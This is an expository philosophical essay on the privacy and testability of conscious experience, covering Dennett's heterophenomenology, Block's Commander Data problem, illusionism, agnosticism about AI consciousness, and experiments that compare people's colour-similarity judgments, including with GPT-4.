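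The commentator Clark suggested that scientists might still discover a property that brain events acquire at a definite moment and that makes them conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne called it "property K" and asked what reason anyone could have for picking it out. Suppose the candidates are an early response in the visual system and a later, wider pattern of activity. Both occur when people clearly see a spot and say so, so these cases don't tell us which one matters. We would need a case in which the early response occurs alone. A likely example is metacontrast, in which experimenters flash a disc and then a ring that fits closely around the disc's position. People say they saw only the ring, yet they do better than chance when they have to guess whether there were two flashes. If we trust their report that they didn't see the disc, the early response isn't enough for consciousness. But an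 Orwellian will say that they saw the disc and immediately forgot it.

Dennett and Kinsbourne's point about evidence is strong, but scientists might still prefer to trust the denial because the resulting theory is simpler or fits better with what they know about memory. Smart gave the same kind of reason for preferring the brain-process theory to dualism. Dennett and Kinsbourne could rule out this reason in advance only by saying that there is nothing for such a theory to be right about.

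### First-person operationalism

Dennett had a more general reason for thinking so. In *Consciousness Explained* he called his model "first-person operationalism". Operationalism is the view that a concept means no more than the procedure for applying it. *Privileged Access and Qualia* (Smythe, 2015) quotes a passage in which Dennett denied that a person could be conscious of a stimulus without believing that they were. He thought the alternative would require facts about how things really seem to someone even if they don't seem to that person to seem that way, which he found bizarre.

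Dennett (1993) was willing to be called a verificationist about this one subject, writing in *The Message is* that "verificationism makes sense precisely in the case of consciousness". He said that only a reason to believe in some "real seeming" about which the person's own judgements were inconclusive could overrule him. His "judgements" included considered verdicts and also the many small brain states that represent things as being one way or another, whether or not the person would go on to endorse them.

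Dennett's requirement differs from Carnap's, which was that other people must be able to test a claim about Ann's feelings through her body. It also differs from the Frege–Schlick view, which lets Ann compare her own colours over time. Dennett gave her less authority than that view does over how her experiences have changed, but almost complete authority over how things seem to her now.

Dennett's method for studying consciousness follows from this. In *Who's On First?* (2003), he called it *heterophenomenology*, the study of someone else's experience. Experimenters record the sounds a person makes, interpret them as statements, and use these to work out what the person believes about their own experience. They don't assume that the beliefs are true.

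Dennett thought that good psychologists already worked this way. When people judge whether two drawings show the same solid object from different angles, most say that they rotate one of them in their mind. Roger Shepard and his students tested these reports by timing the answers, and found that the time increased steadily with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees in practised subjects. Other psychologists proposed different explanations of the same timings, and the debate continued.

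Dennett (1993), in *Living on the Edge*, gave an example of what people are not in a position to report. Someone walks into a room whose walls are covered with identical photographs of Marilyn Monroe, and it seems to them that they see many detailed Marilyns. They are right about what seems to be there, but they have no special authority on whether their brain contains a detailed image of each photograph.

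The philosopher Joseph Levine objected that the data for a theory of consciousness are experiences, not just what people judge about them. Dennett replied that if Ann has experiences she doesn't believe she has, they are as inaccessible to her as to anyone else, so they can't add to her data. If she believes in experiences she doesn't have, scientists have to explain the belief. This is a good argument about method, and it supports the scientific version of the testability premise. It shows that unnoticed experiences would be useless as data, but not that there aren't any.

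Chalmers preferred to treat reports as a fallible guide to experience, trusted unless there is reason to doubt them. Dennett challenged him to name an experiment that Chalmers's approach would allow and heterophenomenology would not. Chalmers admitted there was none and said the difference lay in how to interpret the results. Dennett concluded that the difference was one of style or emphasis. His conclusion applies the testability premise to a dispute about method, and it will persuade only those who already accept that premise.

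### Whether the argument depends on verificationism

The Canadian philosopher William Seager objected that all of Dennett's thought experiments depend on verificationism, which he considered a very suspect doctrine about facts in general. He thought a minimal notion of qualitative experience could survive them. *Verificationism Revisited* notes that the doctrine is in such disrepute that philosophers reject a position as soon as they find a verificationist basis for it. The charge is more useful if we ask which of Dennett's steps depend on verificationism.

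The Brainstorm machine, the two operations and the coffee tasters show that certain observations wouldn't favour one hypothesis over another. Anyone who accepts only the evidential version can agree, and that is enough for the dilemma as long as its target is direct knowledge of whether one's qualia have changed. If qualia are by definition known in this way, it follows that there aren't any.

Seager's charge does apply to Dennett's argument against people who have dropped direct knowledge from their definition of qualia and say only that there is some way the coffee tastes to Chase. They can say that after Chase recovers from surgery, sugar either tastes sweet to him again or doesn't, although nobody will ever know which. Dennett needs the meaning version to deny this on the ground that no evidence could decide it. He also argues that there is no taste apart from a person's reactions to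 it. That would make the question empty whether or not anyone could test it, but his opponents deny this claim.

Smythe argued that the past is full of facts that nobody can check. He might once have loved cocoa and since forgotten it, without anyone else having known. He asked several friends who had never studied philosophy, and all of them said that a headache they had completely forgotten was still a headache they had had. He also thought Chase's case might be testable, since scientists could follow a drinker's taste receptors over the years and find that hot coffee had altered them.

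The forgotten headache is a good objection to the view that a past experience has to be checkable now, but first-person operationalism requires only that the person believed they were in pain at the time, which Smythe presumably did. Dennett and Kinsbourne say that if a brain operation gave you a false memory of meeting a woman in a hat at a party on Sunday, you still wouldn't have experienced her on Sunday, however vivid the memory was on Monday. So Dennett could accept that a person had forgotten experiences. He ruled out experiences that the person was never in a position to notice, even while having them. The objection is stronger against what he says about Chase, who tasted the coffee six years ago and noticed how it tasted.

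### Seeming and judging

In 1988 Dennett ridiculed the idea that people are infallible about their qualia. *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* (1997) points out that his own operationalism makes their reports infallible, since on that view nobody can be conscious of a stimulus without believing that they are. The article also argues that he misdescribed his opponents, who can hold that people sometimes misjudge how things seem to them without holding that things can seem one way while seeming to seem another.

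Dennett had an answer to the complaint about infallibility. In "Quining Qualia" he had allowed that we could let a person's judgements settle what their qualia are, just as Dostoevsky settles that Raskolnikov's hair is light brown, and nobody asks how he knows. But Dennett thought such qualia would be useless to their defenders, who wanted qualia to be facts that physicalism has trouble explaining. The other point is harder for him to answer, because people do seem to misjudge their experiences. For example, they overestimate how much detail they see at the edge of their vision, and "I was wrong about how it looked to me" doesn't sound bizarre.

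Carman (2007), in *Dennett on seeming*, objected that Dennett had implausibly reduced sensory appearances to judgements. He thought the reports Dennett relied on showed only that very small-scale appearances are indeterminate. Someone could then agree that the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts of the colour experiment don't really differ, and still hold that seeing red is more than judging that something is red.

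Shoemaker defended the overnight swap against Dennett by imagining one that affects only a small range of shades. Dennett considered someone for whom crimson and chartreuse change places, and who then learns to use the words correctly again. If crimson used to remind her of Harvard and no longer does, her reactions haven't gone back to normal, and other people can find this out. If all her associations have moved across too, nothing looks strange to her any more. Shoemaker would say that the strangeness has worn off and the colours are still swapped. Dennett asked what reason he could give for saying this rather than that the colours have swapped back.

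Human colour experience may be too asymmetrical for an undetectable swap, so Shoemaker also appealed to imaginary creatures whose colours are arranged so symmetrically that a swap wouldn't change their reactions. Dennett answered that such creatures wouldn't think they had qualia. In his view, red seems to have a character of its own because of everything we associate with it, and creatures with no such associations would find no difference between one colour experience and another. But they could still tell two shades apart side by side, so it is hard to see why they would think the shades looked the same.

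Block thought that Dennett and Kinsbourne had assumed without argument that there is no *phenomenal consciousness*, his term for the felt side of experience as opposed to what a person judges, reports or uses in reasoning. He suggested that some of the brain's representations of a spot might be phenomenally conscious and others not. Which ones were conscious would then decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts, even if the person's judgements couldn't. Dennett and Kinsbourne asked how anyone would find this out. If scientists ask the person, the answer will fit both accounts. If the person watches their own brain activity on a scanner, they still have to judge what they are experiencing as they watch, and Block had said that experience isn't just a matter of judgement.

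Their question is serious for anyone who hopes to study phenomenal consciousness in a laboratory. It doesn't show that Block was wrong, because he could accept that some facts about phenomenal consciousness can't be tested by any experiment. He thought that we know of phenomenal consciousness by being acquainted with it. Dennett replied that when we seem to be acquainted with it, we are forming beliefs, and that these beliefs are what science has to explain. Looking harder at a red spot can't settle this, because both men expect the viewer to say that it looks red.

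## 1990 to today: physicalist accounts that keep private experience

Since 1990 many physicalists have sided with Block against Dennett. They accept that experience is real and in some sense private, and deny that this is a problem for physicalism. Whether they can do so depends on what "private" means. Philosophers have used the word for at least four claims about Ann's experiences:

- Only Ann has them.
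- Ann learns of them by a route that nobody else has.
- Nobody can know what they are like without having had similar ones.
- They could have been different, or missing, even if everything physical had been the same.

If experience supervenes on the physical, two people can't differ in their experiences unless something physical differs too. Their experiences can still be private in other ways. Suppose that each of Ann's experiences is a process in her brain. Her headache is then hers alone in the way that her sneeze is. She knows about it through nerve connections inside her head, while Ben has to ask her or use a scanner. Perhaps, too, people can form the idea of how a headache feels only by having had one. All of this could be true even though an exact physical copy of Ann, in the same surroundings, would have exactly the same headache.

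The British philosopher David Papineau believes in supervenience because physical causes seem to be enough to produce every physical event, including a yell. If a non-physical pain also caused the yell, the yell would have two sufficient causes. *Is the Mystery an Illusion?*, which discusses this argument, compares this double causation to a person dying when two bullets enter his heart at the same time. If a non-physical pain caused nothing, it would be unlike anything else in nature.

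In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau grants that two people's colour experiences could conceivably be swapped. But he argues that if experiences are physical, and normal people's brains are alike in the relevant ways when they look at ripe tomatoes, then tomatoes look the same to all of them. Someone who doubts physicalism will also doubt this inference from similar brains to similar experiences.

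Some physicalists allow less privacy. Crabb, in *Reductive Physicalism and Phenomenal Properties*, starts from the requirement that observers be able, in principle, to notice and understand anything a person can notice about their own state. This rules out the claim that nobody can know what an experience is like without having had a similar one.

### The bat and Mary

That claim became central to the debate when Thomas Nagel asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. He thought bats' experience must be so different from ours that we couldn't learn what it is like from any knowledge of their behaviour or physiology. Nagel didn't conclude that physicalism is false, but Jackson did in 1982. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Since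 she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson concluded that she had learned a non-physical one. Mary could have predicted the result of every public test before she left, so what she learns must come from a first-person test.

In *The Neurophilosophy of Subjectivity*, Mandik notes that few people think Mary would be surprised by a new shade of grey or by her first 17-sided polygon. So the claim about knowledge should be that, for at least one type of experience, a person can know what it is like only after having a relevantly similar one. Mandik doubts even this. People learn their height through some conscious experience, but no particular kind is necessary, since a blind person can learn it too. He thinks it is an empirical question whether knowing what red looks like requires a particular kind of experience, and that the case against this is at least as good as the case for it.

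### Two ways of thinking about one property

Earlier physicalists tended to deny that Mary learns any new fact or that zombies are even conceivable. Papineau thinks these replies fail. Like many physicalists now, he follows the American philosopher Brian Loar, who suggested in "Phenomenal States" (1990) that Ann can think about one physical property using two kinds of concept. She acquires one kind from science and the other, a *phenomenal concept*, by having an experience and attending to it. Nobody can tell just by examining the two concepts that they pick out the same property, just as nobody can tell from the word "water" that water is H₂O.

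Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, gives the example of a cramp. Someone can think of it as "this sudden involuntary muscle contraction", or can attend to how it feels and think of it as "this thing in my leg", but both thoughts are about the same cramp. Similarly, Mary could already think about the experience of red in neurological terms, and outside the room she acquires a second way to think about it, which gives her new knowledge of a fact she already knew.

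Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation marks, which make a name for a word by enclosing the word itself. Someone using such a concept thinks "that experience: …" and fills the gap with the experience or an imagined version of it. This explains why Mary had to see red before she could form the concept, since until then she had nothing to put in the gap.

The main objection is that attending to a pain seems to do more than point at it. In *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, Goff describes a game in which he guesses his friend David's favourite property. The words "David's favourite property" pick out the right one, but Goff doesn't know what it is until David tells him that it is being spherical. Goff thinks that attending to a pain is like being told the answer, because it reveals what pain is. It doesn't reveal any nerve cells, so he concludes that pain isn't a brain process.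 He also argues that someone who has just lost a leg can be completely certain of feeling a particular agony, but can't be as certain that there is a laptop in front of them, because the laptop could be a computer-generated illusion. Direct acquaintance with the nature of the agony would explain the difference.

Papineau replies that our most basic concepts refer to things through facts we don't grasp, such as causes and history, without revealing the nature of those things. His model offers a different explanation of the certainty. If the thought "that experience" contains the agony, nobody can think it without being in agony, whatever agony is made of. So the certainty doesn't favour Goff, who has to rely on the impression that pain's nature is revealed to us. The philosopher Darragh Byrne accepts in *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent?* that experiences don't appear to us as physical,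 but thinks that phenomenal concepts are neutral about whether they are. Smart had said something similar about reports of after-images.

Papineau admits that it is hard to believe that a pain is a brain process, but he thinks this is because we mistake a difference between concepts for a difference between things. Fodor objected in the London Review of Books that the intuition ought to disappear once we learn of the mistake, and it doesn't. A physicalist can answer that many visual illusions also persist after they are explained. Block thinks we still have no idea how the concepts of a pain and a brain process could pick out the same thing, just as physicists before Einstein had no idea how the concepts of mass and energy could.

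### Subjective physicalism

The American philosopher Robert Howell accepts more of Jackson's argument. In *Consciousness and the Limits of Objectivity* (2013) he defends *subjective physicalism*, the view that everything is physical but no objective theory can give a complete understanding of the world, because we can fully understand some physical states only by being in them. On this view, Mary's books leave something out because they are objective.

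Howell thinks this is as much a problem for dualists as for physicalists. If Mary's books had also described non-physical properties and the laws connecting them with brains, she would still have learned something when she saw red. So if the story refutes objective physicalism, it also refutes objective dualism.

Critics can object that this is really dualism. If being in a state reveals something that a complete physical description omits, the state seems to have a non-physical feature. Howell can reply that there is one state, which people may describe or undergo, and that the physical facts guarantee everything about it. His view satisfies supervenience, since a physical copy of Mary would see red just as she does, but it fails Crabb's stricter requirement. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends partly on whether "physical" means "open to complete objective description" or "fixed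 by the physical facts".

### Illusionism

The British philosopher Keith Frankish argued in 2016 that physicalists should instead treat phenomenal consciousness as an illusion. Illusionists think our concept of conscious experience requires features that nothing physical could have. As physicalists, they conclude that nothing has those features, so there is no private experience for physicalism to leave out. When we hit a thumb, they say, the resulting brain processes are real, but we misrepresent them to ourselves.

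The obvious objection to illusionism is that people can be wrong about whether there is a puddle on the road, but not about whether they are in pain, because seeming to feel pain is feeling pain. Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism*, describe an answer Kammerer gave in 2021. He suggested that the mental mechanism we use to think about minds gives us a concept of experience that makes it impossible to think we only seem to have an experience. If he is right, illusionism would strike us as absurd even if it were true, so its seeming absurd doesn't prove it false. But his answer doesn't give anyone in pain a reason to think they are wrong about being in pain.

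Brown and Papineau think that illusionists and physicalists like Loar have no substantial disagreement, because both believe that everything that exists is physical. When physicists in the nineteenth century discovered that heat is not a fluid, they concluded that caloric, the supposed heat fluid, doesn't exist. When astronomers discovered that stars are not attached to spheres rotating around the earth, they didn't conclude that there are no stars. Brown and Papineau argue that the earlier use of "caloric" and "star" didn't determine whether scientists should keep either word. Scientists could have said that caloric had turned out to be a form of motion. Brown and Papineau think we face a similar choice about whether to keep using the word "conscious".

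Brown and Papineau's diagnosis resembles the testability premise, since no observation would favour illusionism over Loar's view. But they base it on the two sides' agreement about what exists, not on the absence of a test. The diagnosis doesn't extend to Chalmers, who thinks both sides are wrong about what exists.

### Zombies and first-person evidence

Zombies are a harder case for the testability premise than swapped colours. Ann's colours might differ from Ben's because of some difference in their nerves, which a surgeon could find. A zombie matches a conscious person in every physical respect, so no scan, operation or conversation could distinguish them. Chalmers thinks that the laws of nature rule out zombies but logic doesn't. He thinks this refutes physicalism, because the physical facts alone then don't guarantee experience. Physicalists like Loar accept that zombies are conceivable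 but deny that they are possible.

If only public tests count, the premise implies that "Ann feels pain" and "Ann is a zombie who behaves as if in pain" are the same hypothesis. If first-person tests count, they are different, because Ann can observe that she feels pain. People can use this test to find out that they aren't zombies, but a zombie could never use it to find out that it was one. Schlick accepted a test for life after death with the same limitation, so he would have had little reason to exclude Ann's.

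Chalmers holds that our own experience rules out our being zombies. But Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, also describes a difficulty for this claim, which he calls the paradox of phenomenal judgment. His zombie twin sits at a computer writing about the mysteries of consciousness, praises deep greens and purples, and argues with zombie physicalists, who in that world are right. The physical processes in the twin's body explain everything it writes. The same processes occur in Chalmers, so they explain everything he writes too, without mentioning experience. He traces the difficulty to four claims:

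1. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The physical facts logically guarantee what people judge about their consciousness, if a judgment is defined by its function.
3. The physical facts don't logically guarantee that anyone is conscious.
4. We know that we are conscious.

The first three claims imply that we would judge ourselves conscious whether or not we were, which makes it hard to see how the fourth can be true.

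Chalmers argues that such judgments aren't surprising. He imagines a robot that perceives its surroundings and can reflect on what it perceives. Its designers wouldn't need to give it detailed access to its own circuits. If somebody asked how it knew that a tricycle was red, it would probably answer that the tricycle just looks red, not that sensors 78 to 84 were active in a certain way. It might go on to wonder why red looks the way it does. We can explain all of this without deciding whether the robot is conscious.

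According to Chalmers, the strongest argument for denying that there is anything more to explain is that we should treat experience as atheists treat gods, whose existence seems less likely once we can explain why people believe in them. He replies that people proposed gods to explain other things, such as the apparent design of nature, whereas experience is itself one of the things we need to explain.

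What the first-person test shows depends on what we count as its result. Suppose Ann compares the hypothesis that she is a zombie with the hypothesis that she is an ordinary person with the same body:

- If the result is that she *judges* that she is in pain, both hypotheses make it equally probable, and she learns nothing.
- If the result is the *pain*, its probability is 0 if she is a zombie, so it rules that hypothesis out.

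Chalmers takes the pain itself to be the evidence. He argues that if people knew of their experiences only through a causal or other reliable link, they could always wonder whether the link had failed. He thinks we are certain of being conscious, so our knowledge must have a different basis, and that having the experience justifies the belief. He answers "So what?" to the objection that he would have had the belief even without the experience. On his view, he has evidence that is unavailable to his twin, although both say the same things about it.

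This is consistent, but it makes the first-person test very unlike other tests. We normally rely on a thermometer because its reading would have been different if the temperature had been different, but Ann would have reached the same verdict if there had been no pain. If a test's verdict must depend on what it tests, Ann has no test for being a zombie, even if she has evidence that she isn't one. Chalmers accepts that she cannot turn this evidence into a public argument, since a zombie would say the same words.

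A physicalist who identifies pain with a brain process can say that the pain causes Ann's judgment. Chalmers thinks that the paradox is almost as serious for such a physicalist, because we can still explain the judgment in neural terms that don't imply any experience. But if the identity holds, the neural explanation includes the pain under another name. This reply is therefore as strong as the reasons for believing that pain is a brain process.

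### Commander Data

Block's "harder problem" arises for people who accept both physicalism and the reality of experience. He calls it harder than the "hard problem" of explaining why a particular brain process goes with a particular feeling, or with any feeling. His example is Commander Data, an android from the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Block supposes that Data's inner states relate to one another and to his behaviour in all the ways that common sense recognises in people. If something damages him, he says that it hurts and tries to avoid it. But his brain works on quite different principles, and anything its mechanisms have in common with ours, they also share with mindless things such as toasters.

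Two physicalist theories disagree about whether the android Data feels pain, as they do about a Martian made of silicon. If pain is a particular kind of biological process, he doesn't feel it, but if it is a functional state, he does. Supporters of both theories can agree about everything Data does and everything engineers find when they open his head. They can also agree about every human being, because in humans the biological process and the functional state occur together.

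Block thinks that Data's behaviour is a reason to believe that he is conscious, but one that further discoveries could cancel. For example, the reason to think an android was in pain would be weaker if engineers found that the state that made it say "ouch" was the kind that regulates the pituitary gland in us and continues in people in an irreversible coma. This doesn't apply to Data, because his mechanisms resemble neither our conscious nor our unconscious ones. Finding that he is made of something different is also not enough to show that he feels nothing. Block concludes that we have no idea yet what would give us good grounds for deciding whether Data is conscious, though he allows that we might some day.

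He considers several proposed tests:

- Someone could connect their brain to Data's and see through his eyes. Block replies that the person's own brain might supply whatever Data's lacked.
- Scientists could discover laws of human consciousness and check whether Data obeys them. For example, people's ratings of brightness follow a power law, rising in proportion to the light's energy raised to a fixed exponent. So do their ratings of how full the mouth feels when it is stuffed with wads of paper. If Data's ratings didn't follow such a law, we would have to know whether it was a law of consciousness or only of human brains, and to know that we would need to know already whether Data was conscious.
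- Searle suggested to Block that the question is empirical, because if he were the device, he would know. Block doesn't think that this makes it testable in any ordinary sense.

McLaughlin, who had defended the identity theory with Hill, objected that what a creature is made of matters more than how it functions when we judge whether it is conscious. He argued that we think babies are conscious although they function very differently from adults, and that we wouldn't think the same of a robot just because it behaved like a baby. Block agrees that shared biology is a large part of our reason for believing that other people have experiences. But he thinks similar behaviour is also a reason, and that McLaughlin has given no evidence against the theory that pain is a functional state.

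Chalmers's argument from replacing neurons with chips doesn't support that theory, because it concerns duplicates that copy the brain's organisation in fine detail, while Data matches us only in the ways we know about from common sense.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same observations by asking which explains more. Molten glass hardens without forming the regular lattice that water forms when it freezes, and Block notes that scientists therefore treat these as two processes instead of counting both as freezing. By the same standard, we should prefer a theory that identifies pain with one kind of physical process and treats Data's state as another kind. Yet if Data's state feels like pain, it is pain, whatever produces it. So Block thinks the only physicalist theory we could have reason to accept implies that Data isn't conscious, even though we have no good grounds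 for saying that he isn't. He imagines Data telling a court that the court's inability to find out whether he is conscious doesn't show that he is a zombie. Block therefore rejects the meaning version of the testability premise, but he accepts that nobody now has the evidence to settle whether Data is conscious.

### Whether there is an answer to find

Papineau draws a different conclusion from a similar case. Suppose that a physical process P and a more abstract structure S both occur exactly when people say they are in pain. A "silicon doppelganger" has S without P. Its answer can't show whether it is in pain, because S ensures that it will say yes either way. The same would be true of a person whose pain mechanisms surgeons had replaced with silicon ones. If men and women turned out to have different neurons doing the same job, women could trust one another's reports of pain but not men's.

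Papineau thinks that phenomenal concepts are vague and that nothing about them determines whether "pain" refers to P or to S, so science isn't missing a fact here. He compares this to quotation. If I tell someone to write "cat" again, I haven't said whether they must use the same typeface. Similarly, when Ann thinks "that experience", P and S are both present, and nothing in her thought determines which one she means. According to *No way into Moggy's mind* in Times Higher Education, his view is that not even an omniscient God could decide such cases.

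This conclusion is stronger than the testability premise would support, because Papineau's argument is about what fixes the reference of a concept. Block replies that such vagueness should disappear if we make the concept precise. We could decide that "conscious" applies only to creatures with a biology like ours and still wonder whether Data's state feels the same as ours. Papineau has to say that this question is vague too, because it uses the same concept of feeling. According to the Times Higher Education review, he doesn't claim that it is vague *for the octopus* whether it feels pain, only that our concept isn't precise enough. But if there is definitely something it is like for the octopus, or definitely nothing, then the question about the octopus seems to have an answer. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006), a critical article in *Dialectica*, also concludes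 that his argument fails.

The British philosopher Tom McClelland defends a more cautious position. In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (McClelland 2024; published in *Mind & Language* in December 2025), he starts from the principle that a view about whether AI could be conscious should rest on solid scientific evidence. Supporters of functional theories think a machine with the right organisation would be conscious, while supporters of biological theories think it would only simulate consciousness. McClelland argues that both go beyond the evidence, which comes from studying conscious organisms. That evidence may support cautious conclusions about other animals, but not about machines that share our organisation without our biology. SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher* reports him saying that it is hard to test prawns for consciousness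 but far harder to test AI.

McClelland's agnosticism applies the evidential version of the testability premise to machines. It doesn't imply that functional and biological theories mean the same thing, or that the question of whether machines are conscious has no answer. Others estimate a probability. According to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Chalmers suggested in 2023 that there was about a 25% chance of conscious AI within a decade. Such an estimate can reflect how plausible someone finds functional theories even if nobody has tested them against biological ones, so it doesn't show that McClelland has overlooked any evidence.

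McClelland's doubts don't extend to Ben. Ben's neurons are much like Ann's and do the same work, so people who tie experience to biology and those who tie it to function both expect him to feel pain when he hits his thumb.

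## 1996 to 2026: experiments that compare one person's experience with another's

Physicalists expect tomatoes to look the same to Ann and Ben because their visual systems are alike. That is an inference from brains to experiences, and since the 1990s researchers have looked for evidence closer to the experiences themselves. Many start from the idea that each colour has its own pattern of similarities to the others. Orange, for example, looks more like red than like blue. Once someone has described enough of these similarities, perhaps only orange fits orange's pattern. If so, researchers could detect swapped colours, because a person who had them would describe different similarities from everyone else.

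### Which swaps would show

Psychologists represent colours as points in a three-dimensional space, where the distance between two points is how different the colours look. The three axes run from green to red, blue to yellow and dark to light. A swap of colour experiences stays hidden in people's similarity judgments only if it preserves every distance, which requires the space to be symmetrical.

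In 1999 the American psychologist Stephen Palmer worked through the possible swaps of colour experience. He began with a literal "inverted spectrum", which reverses the rainbow, so that red changes places with violet and orange with blue. When Ann looks at an orange, she has the experience Ben has when he looks at the sky. Most people say that orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while a pure blue doesn't look like a mixture of anything. If Ben asks Ann which things have a mixed colour, she will say that the sky does and the orange doesn't, so he will notice the difference at once.

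Exchanging only red and green is harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tomato scores +6 on the green-to-red scale and a banana scores +1, a difference of 5. The swap reverses the signs, so the tomato scores −6 and the banana −1, and they still differ by 5. The other two scales don't change. Every pair of colours therefore looks exactly as similar to Ann as to Ben.

Palmer thought that this swap and two others might go undetected. The second exchanges blue with yellow and dark with light, because vivid yellows are lighter than vivid blues. The third combines all three exchanges. But real colour space may be too asymmetrical for any of them to work. The American philosopher C. L. Hardin pointed out that a darkened yellow turns brown, which people see as a different colour, while a darkened blue still looks blue. Pale red also has its own name, pink, but pale green doesn't.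 Palmer accepted that his three swaps would work only if some of these categories don't matter.

He also drew a more general conclusion, which he called the isomorphism constraint. Behaviour can reveal how a person's experiences are related to one another, but not any difference between two sets of experiences related in the same way. In *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, Harrison (1999) replied that there are no such differences, because nobody can coherently describe two sets of experiences that differ in quality but share all their relations. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) accepts the limit on what behaviour can show, and adds that colour experience also depends on relations to things outside colour space. That would make a hidden swap harder still, since the swapped colours would also have to keep their links to warmth, food and mood.

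### Matching colours without their names

Researchers who compare two people's judgments of how similar colours are usually assume that one person's red corresponds to the other's, then measure how closely the judgments agree. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, dropped that assumption. They gave a computer only each group's judged distances between colours, without labels, and had it find the best match between the two groups' colours.

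A case with three colours shows how this is possible. Suppose Ann rates the difference between red and orange as 2, between red and blue as 6, and between orange and blue as 8. Ben rates the same three chips, but their names have been replaced with X, Y and Z. He rates the difference between X and Y as 2, between Y and Z as 6, and between X and Z as 8. The only match that fits is X for orange, Y for red and Z for blue. If the computer tried X for red and Y for orange, two of the three distances would each be wrong by 2. But if Ann and Ben had both placed red and orange at a distance of 7 from blue, the two matches would fit equally well, and the computer couldn't tell whether Ben's red and orange were swapped relative to Ann's.

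With many colours the computer allows partial matches. It gives a weight G<sub>ik</sub> to the match between colour *i* in one group and colour *k* in the other, and looks for the weights that make this sum small, with an added term that smooths the search:

Σ (D<sub>ij</sub> − D′<sub>kl</sub>)² G<sub>ik</sub> G<sub>jl</sub>

Here D and D′ are the distances in the two groups, and the sum runs over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*.

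The researchers recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported that they were colour-blind, and checked the reports with an online test. They used 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Since no participant rated more than 162 pairs, the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups. The figures below show how often the right colour was the computer's best match, or among its best three or five.

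| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The usual method would have missed the failure in the third row. In one pair of groups, the typical and colour-blind distances correlated at 0.66, which suggests broad agreement. But reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people, and this seems to have prevented a match.

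The first row counts against a general red-green swap. If everyone in one group had such a swap, and colour experience were as asymmetric as Hardin thought, the computer should have matched that group's reds with the other group's greens. Instead, it matched reds with reds or with similar colours. But the comparison pooled each group's answers, so three people with swapped colours in a group of 128 would hardly affect the average. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison of two individuals would take more than 4,000 judgments from each. When the University of Tokyo announced the results, it promised follow-up studies comparing individuals.

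Someone who believes in undetectable differences can also cite Schlick's example of an observer whose greens are like other people's musical tones. If the tones were related to each other as colours are, the computer would match them perfectly. Kawakita and colleagues accept this, saying that two people must have matching structures to have the same experiences, but that matching structures don't guarantee it. They compared only the structure of experience, as far as people's ratings express it. They also warn that the ratings may reflect what people know about colours as well as how colours look.

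*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* uses unsupervised alignment to compare people's colour similarity ratings with those from GPT-4, an AI system trained largely on text. The method could match GPT-4's colours with those of people with typical vision. It failed to match colour-blind people's colours with either, pairing only 1.08% correctly with GPT-4's and 7.53% with those of people with typical vision. By this measure, GPT-4 is more like a person with typical vision than a colour-blind person is. Kawakita and colleagues don't conclude from this that language models see colours. In its similarity ratings, a language model comes close to the "color machine" Palmer had imagined, which handles colours as people do but experiences nothing. Some critics had objected that Palmer underestimated how complicated such a machine would have to be.

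Two papers from August 2026 take the programme further. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* predicts that similarity ratings will be most useful for tastes and smells, whose relations are less obvious than those of colours. For example, few people could say whether most drinkers would find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* compares the ratings to the way chemists learn about an element from its reactions and the light it gives off, without looking inside the atom. It relies on integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects within a system, and aims to show that "all quality is structure". If that were true, the musical tones would be ruled out, because two experiences with the same full structure would be the same experience. But similarity ratings can't establish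 this, because they would be the same whether quality is structure or merely has one.

### People whose pigments may be exchanged

Some people's genes may cause them to experience red the way others experience green, and vice versa. Nida-Rümelin's *Pseudonormal Vision* (1996) drew philosophers' attention to this possibility, which colour scientists had discussed since the 1970s.

The retina has three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, which Nida-Rümelin calls B-, G- and R-cones. Each normally contains its own light-absorbing pigment. In a simple model, two nerve channels compare how strongly light stimulates the three kinds. If *b*, *g* and *r* are the average levels of stimulation, then:

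- the red-green channel carries *r* − *g*, and a positive value produces a reddish look and a negative value a greenish one;
- the yellow-blue channel carries *g* + *r* − *b*, and a positive value produces a yellowish look and a negative value a bluish one.

Red-green colour-blind people have the same pigment in their G-cones and R-cones, so *r* always equals *g* and nothing looks reddish or greenish. In some of them, a gene puts the G pigment in the R-cones, and in others, a different gene puts the R pigment in the G-cones. A man who inherited both genes would have the two pigments swapped and would not be colour-blind.

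Suppose a light gives a normal observer the values *b* = 10, *g* = 30 and *r* = 50. The red-green channel carries +20 and the yellow-blue channel +70, so the light looks orange. In a man with exchanged pigments, *g* is 50 and *r* is 30. His yellow-blue channel still carries +70, but his red-green channel carries −20, so the model predicts that the light looks yellowish green to him, though he has called such lights "orange" since childhood. Colour scientists call his vision *pseudonormal*, and T. P. Piantanida estimated in 1974 that about 14 men in 10,000 have it. If that is right, the expected number among Kawakita and colleagues' 426 typical participants is less than one, even if all of them were men.

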